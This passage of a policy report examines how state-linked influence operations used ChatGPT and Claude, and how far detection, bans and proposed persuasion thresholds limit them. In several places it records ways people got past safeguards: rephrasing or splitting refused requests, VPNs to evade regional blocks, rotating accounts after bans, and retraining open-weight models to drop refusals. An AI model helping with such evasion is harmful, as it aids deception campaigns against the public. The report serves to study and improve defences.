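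3. Stories about the events appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press. The operators claimed to have placed them, and Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, notes that OpenAI confirmed the articles existed.
4. A Polish report prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest refusing entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

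NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) attributes the high rating to the politician's response. A school event held because of a forged email might also count as the "concrete action" that defines Category 6. But the operators seem to have wanted the events mainly as material for news stories, so Category 5 is a reasonable choice.

The public evidence is strongest for the later steps. Anyone can read the articles and the politician's remarks, but the account of the forged email comes from reports in which the operators were trying to impress their superiors. OpenAI warned that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and that nobody should take their claims of impact at face value. Lautman says their claims included a false story about Argentina's president, Javier Milei, buying Cartier collars for his dogs, and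 anti-Milei graffiti in Buenos Aires. Others had already linked both to Politology, a Russian influence network with roots in the organisation of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin. OpenAI could not establish whether Politology was also behind Dark Clark, so it is hard to say how much of this was boasting.

Even if the operators sent the email, they were exploiting an old quarrel. Many Poles already reviled Bandera, and a politician who wanted to exclude his admirers had reasons unrelated to Russia. The rating shows that the story reached the politician, but not that it changed the politician's mind.

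*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes other fakes by Dark Clark. One TikTok video falsely claimed that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine, and the outlet Lupa Media reported on it in March. During protests in Bolivia in May, the group released a fake recording of a water company employee saying that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government issued a denial. Johnson calls the October cases the first high-impact campaigns OpenAI had reported, although the two February operations in Category 4 had already reached the same level as the Iranian one.

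AI's contribution is difficult to isolate. The operators used ChatGPT mostly for internal reports, but Antoniuk reports that they also used it to forge supposedly leaked papers and write scripts for audio clips, and that some of this material spread online. The scripts were a small part of the work but could still have been important, because one convincing recording may have more effect than hundreds of comments. But Russian operatives could easily have written a few lines for an invented water company employee without a language model, and a persuasion threshold set at the level of a "country-wide change agent" would hardly have applied to such scripts.

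### Bogus Bylines and the value of a real outlet

The Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, depended more on AI for its public material. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to write pitches to editors and polish long articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the seven names in about a dozen outlets, dated from July 2025 to October 2026.

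The "almost 100 articles" were published in quite different ways. The London-based Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to NBC News figures that NPR cites. Another persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts in advance. Some of the other articles were syndicated copies. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but that is its potential audience, not the number of people who read an article. Johnson notes that the stories often drew few comments or reactions.

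The same operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted little attention. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2. The comparison is useful because the same group used OpenAI's models for both, and the main difference was where the text appeared.

OpenAI draws a similar conclusion from the 30 covert influence operations it has exposed. According to Bot Mutiny, the company found that operations that placed content in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. If reach is measured by the rating, this is partly true by definition, because an operation earns Category 4 when mainstream media amplify it. Fish Food had large audiences without any such coverage. Still, an outlet has readers and a reputation that a new account lacks. OpenAI's conclusion also has some independent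 support, since thousands of fake comments failed to find an audience.

Placing articles under false names is an old technique. OpenAI wrote that the two October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI also helped the Iranians produce language that "looked and felt and read authentic", to the point where legitimate outlets published it. He thought an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years earlier.

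That is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement. Good prose alone was not enough for the International Union of Virtual Media, the Iranian operation exposed in May 2024. It also used OpenAI's models to write and translate long articles, but it published them on its own website and did not get beyond Category 2. Bogus Bylines sent its articles to editors and probably had better models as well, so it is unclear from these two cases how much each change contributed. But if Linvill is right, writing ability helped Bogus Bylines get its articles published. This weakens the argument that better writing makes little difference because operators lack an audience, since better writing can persuade editors to publish an article and so provide an audience.

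## What detection and bans achieved, and what they could miss

Most of the operations OpenAI exposed reached few people. Their small reach would be evidence that enforcement works if bans caused it, but the operations might have failed anyway. Finding out which happened would require knowing how OpenAI finds operations, what banned operators do next and how many operations OpenAI misses.

### From refusal to ban

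OpenAI blocks access from Russia altogether, though the Russian operators it exposed in August and October 2026 got round this with VPNs, which disguise a user's location. For users who do get in, OpenAI describes much the same sequence from case to case:

1. The model refuses some requests. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its models had turned down direct requests from Russian-speaking hackers, who then asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere.
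2. OpenAI detects suspicious use. Its staff look for patterns of behaviour and do not judge single prompts. Some leads come from outside. A tip from Meta, for instance, started the investigation of No Bell.
3. Investigators follow the activity beyond ChatGPT. OpenAI employs analysts, investigators and security engineers who combine its own AI with traditional methods, such as searching social media for posts that match text a suspect generated. The International Burke Institute case began with AI-generated posts and led OpenAI to the much broader operation behind them.
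4. OpenAI bans the accounts.
5. It shares indicators, such as web domains and account names, with other companies. In the October 2026 cases it also gave information to the authorities, according to Bot Mutiny. Its safety teams use the findings to improve detection and the models' behaviour.

Outsiders cannot easily check how well OpenAI's detection and bans work. Some secrecy is sensible, because a full description of the detection methods would help operators evade them. But OpenAI also leaves out figures that would be of little use to operators. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* noted in 2024 that the company had not yet replied when asked exactly how it disrupted malicious users.

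Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported over 40 networks, including hackers and scammers. A year later, its count of covert influence operations was 30. OpenAI does not consistently say how many accounts an operation used. In February 2026 it reported banning one account for No Bell, "a set" for Fish Food and "a number of" accounts for Trolling Stone. It also does not publish the time between an operator's first prompt and the ban. Dark Clark was producing fakes at least six months before OpenAI exposed it, but OpenAI may have banned its accounts before then.

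The most important missing figure is the share of operations that OpenAI catches. The company cannot know it exactly, because it cannot count the operations it hasn't found. It could estimate the share by hiring testers to run mock operations on ChatGPT and counting how many its investigators notice, then publish the result.

### The Chinese "cyber special operations"

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused to help with the six-part plan, which included complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents, accusations that Takaichi had far-right sympathies and an effort to stir up anger about American tariffs.

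At the end of October, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which covered five of the six parts and left out Inner Mongolia. OpenAI concluded that the campaign appeared to have gone ahead without its models, and public evidence supports this. Investigators found a hashtag named in the status report, meaning "right-wing symbiont", on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October, alongside anti-Takaichi memes that OpenAI's models do not appear to have made. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) led with the refusal, which did not stop the campaign.

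It is less clear what the operators used instead. In a monthly report, the user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this, and the claim was about the teams' work in general, not the Takaichi plan specifically. The operators may not have needed a model to finish that plan, since the user had already put most of it into the prompt.

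The editing requests revealed far more than the refused request. According to one document, 300 operators worked in a single province, and other documents mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The user referred to over 100 tactics, many of them meant to frighten or silence Chinese dissidents. By the user's account, operators had spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, posed as US immigration officials to warn a critic in America, and filed thousands of complaints against another critic, Hui Bo, to get X to restrict Hui's account. OpenAI found public traces of some of this. False reports of Jie's death had circulated in August 2023, and X had restricted Hui's account by November 2025. Much of the rest was impossible to verify.

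Testing a model before release could not have uncovered a programme like this. But the discovery depended on someone pasting internal reports into an American company's chatbot. The ban removed one ChatGPT account from an organisation that had hundreds of staff and apparently ran AI models on its own computers. The user still had access about two weeks after asking for help with a smear campaign, and OpenAI does not explain whether investigators missed the first request or left the account open to watch it.

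### Operators who come back or go elsewhere

In 2024, OpenAI banned the accounts behind an influence operation it called A2Z. The next year, Anthropic exposed an operation that used its model Claude, and OpenAI linked that operation to the same actor. This looks like displacement, in which an operator banned by one company moves to another, but the order of events does not prove it. Operators can use several companies' models at once. The person behind No Bell asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini. Stop News, which returned to ChatGPT after its ban, used it to write video prompts apparently meant for other models.

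Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and gives more detail about accounts. One operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news supporting the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024. Anthropic expects that operator to try again. After OpenAI passed on a tip about banned users returning to ChatGPT, Anthropic found an account in Kenya writing batches of 50 tweets, many praising the energy minister. The tip shows that sharing between companies can work, but it also suggests that OpenAI's original ban had not stopped the operators.

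Refusals had a similarly limited effect on Claude's users. An operator in the Central African Republic wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Another customer, linked to a Turkish technology company, was building a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. When Claude refused a request, the customer softened the wording and carried on.

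Anthropic connected the Central African operator to Politology, a Russian network. OpenAI could not establish whether Politology had a role in Dark Clark. If Politology was behind both operations, it used models from two American companies within about a year.

A banned operator has to set up new accounts, often with foreign phone numbers, and risks losing work in progress. Neither company has shown how long this delays operators.

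### Models that operators run themselves

Enforcement does not reach open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. The developer can make a usage policy a condition of the licence, but it cannot see the prompts and has no account to close. A user with some technical skill can also retrain the model so that it stops refusing requests. Well before the recent Chinese cases, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) raised the possibility that propagandists would adapt models specifically for persuasion.

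GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, may be an example of what OpenAI's detection could miss. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported on leaked documents suggesting that the company was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. According to an opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), GoLaxy's public AI platform works with DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. OpenAI could not have found the leaked evidence by monitoring ChatGPT.

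This is a serious gap in enforcement, but a threshold at OpenAI would not close it either. At most, it could keep operators from using an unusually persuasive model until an open-weight model became as persuasive. Social media platforms are better placed to act because they can remove fake accounts no matter which model wrote the posts, as they reportedly did early in the Takaichi campaign.

### Why low reach is hard to interpret

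In GZERO Media's *Generative influence* in 2024, Georgetown University researcher Josh Goldstein warned against reading too much into OpenAI's first report, since nobody knew "what operations have yet to be discovered". That problem remains. The operators who get caught may be unusually careless. Iranian users caught by Anthropic hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers, then repeatedly told Claude where they were and which institution they worked for. Someone who asks only for translations and never mentions an employer leaves much less evidence. If careful operators are also better at reaching people, the published cases make influence operations look weaker than they are.

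The companies' choice of cases may make typical operations look more effective than they are. Anthropic says its examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. OpenAI also publishes case studies, not a random sample, so many dull failures may never appear. Neither set of cases can be used to estimate how far a typical operation reaches.

OpenAI also investigates and rates the misuse of its own product, and it has reasons both to look vigilant and to avoid making ChatGPT look dangerous. In June 2026 it had a further stake, because the Data Center Bandwagon operation was attacking data centers, which OpenAI needs to run its models. Still, OpenAI acknowledged that the operators were exploiting concerns the public already had, and it did not exaggerate their success. It also gave Dark Clark a Category 5 rating, which was unflattering to the company. A more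 basic problem is that OpenAI can lack evidence about part of an operation. Its Category 2 rating for VAGue Focus covered only the public part, because OpenAI said it had too little evidence to assess the covert part.

Low reach could result from bans, weak operators or the general difficulty of finding an audience. The Chinese case helps somewhat to separate these causes. The user recorded that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts (less than 0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments. OpenAI's ban cannot explain this figure, because the unit had already published the posts. The platforms' own removals, poor content and accounts that nobody followed may each explain part of it.

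Anthropic makes a stronger claim for its bans, saying that it stopped several operations before they could build an audience. It often sees operators planning a campaign before any content appears. One of the operations it stopped was a network of about 70 fake news sites, which it traced to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. Anthropic calls this an early disruption, but the network had already published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most of the articles attracted little visible engagement. The ban may have prevented later growth, but it does not explain the low engagement before it.

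Anthropic's ratings follow a pattern similar to OpenAI's. They range from Category 1 to Category 4, and only the Central African operation, which broadcast daily on an FM radio station, received a 4. Two of Anthropic's nine cases began with outside tips, one from OpenAI and one from researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner. Anthropic's own systems had presumably not caught those two by then, and there may be other undetected operations that nobody has reported.

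Researchers outside the AI companies have reached compatible conclusions about what operators produce. In *Cheap Tricks*, a study for the research company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found that AI had made campaigns faster and larger, whereas experts had expected it to make them more sophisticated. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) thinks AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. Academics can also study a real operation without a company's help, as Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) did in *Generative propaganda*, which examined how a propaganda site with ties to Russia adopted AI.

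Outsiders don't have the prompts, the account numbers or the dates of bans. In an opinion article soon after OpenAI's first report, Goldstein and DiResta asked companies for more openness, as CSET's *Propagandists are using AI too* (2024) records.

An operation with a small audience today could still reach a larger one later. Nimmo told NPR in 2024 that operations which fail for years "can suddenly break out if nobody's looking for them". That is a good reason to keep investigating operations with small audiences, even if bans are not why their audiences are small.

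### What a persuasion threshold would have changed

A threshold for persuasive power would probably have changed little in most of the recorded cases. Operators mainly used OpenAI's models for translation, short comments, editing and office work such as status reports. A test of persuasive power does not measure these abilities. If OpenAI had held back a new model for being too persuasive, the operators could have done the same work with an older one. Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering, told reporters in October 2025 that every case the company had disrupted showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to the television station KERO.

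Articles planted in the press are closer to what a threshold was meant to catch. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that a Chinese operator had used ChatGPT to write Spanish-language articles denigrating the United States, and that mainstream Latin American outlets had published them. Bogus Bylines later did something similar. But an article needs only ordinary professional quality to get past an editor, and OpenAI's 2023 framework rated writing of that quality Medium, which did not block a release.

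Supporters of a threshold have a better argument when AI is used for conversation. In one of Anthropic's cases, operators linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement, had Claude read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist. They then used it to hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not know that AI was involved. Anthropic put the operation in Category 2, but that rating doesn't measure whether any of the contacts changed their minds.

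OpenAI has also seen automated conversation used in fraud. A scam network in Cambodia used the company's models to run a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist for a dating service and passed Indonesian men on to human scammers. The network's own figures, which OpenAI could not verify, suggest it was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time. Google's tests for harmful manipulation would at least cover the ability these operators were using.

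Supporters can also reply that reaching a threshold could require the company to set up closer monitoring before it releases a model, without keeping the model off the market or making it less persuasive. For example, OpenAI might have to verify the identity of customers who generate political messages in bulk, or show that its investigators can catch a set share of mock operations. Such safeguards would also affect people who produce dull comments and translations, because they apply to customers regardless of how persuasive the text is.

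OpenAI could adopt all of these measures without a threshold, and it already favours monitoring in its Frontier Governance Framework. With a threshold, though, the monitoring would have to be good enough before the model went on sale. In 2024 Justin Sherman of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, welcomed OpenAI's crackdown but complained to GZERO Media that the company kept releasing the technology "without much pause". OpenAI still had its persuasion thresholds then, but even o3-mini, released the following January, did not score high enough to be held back.
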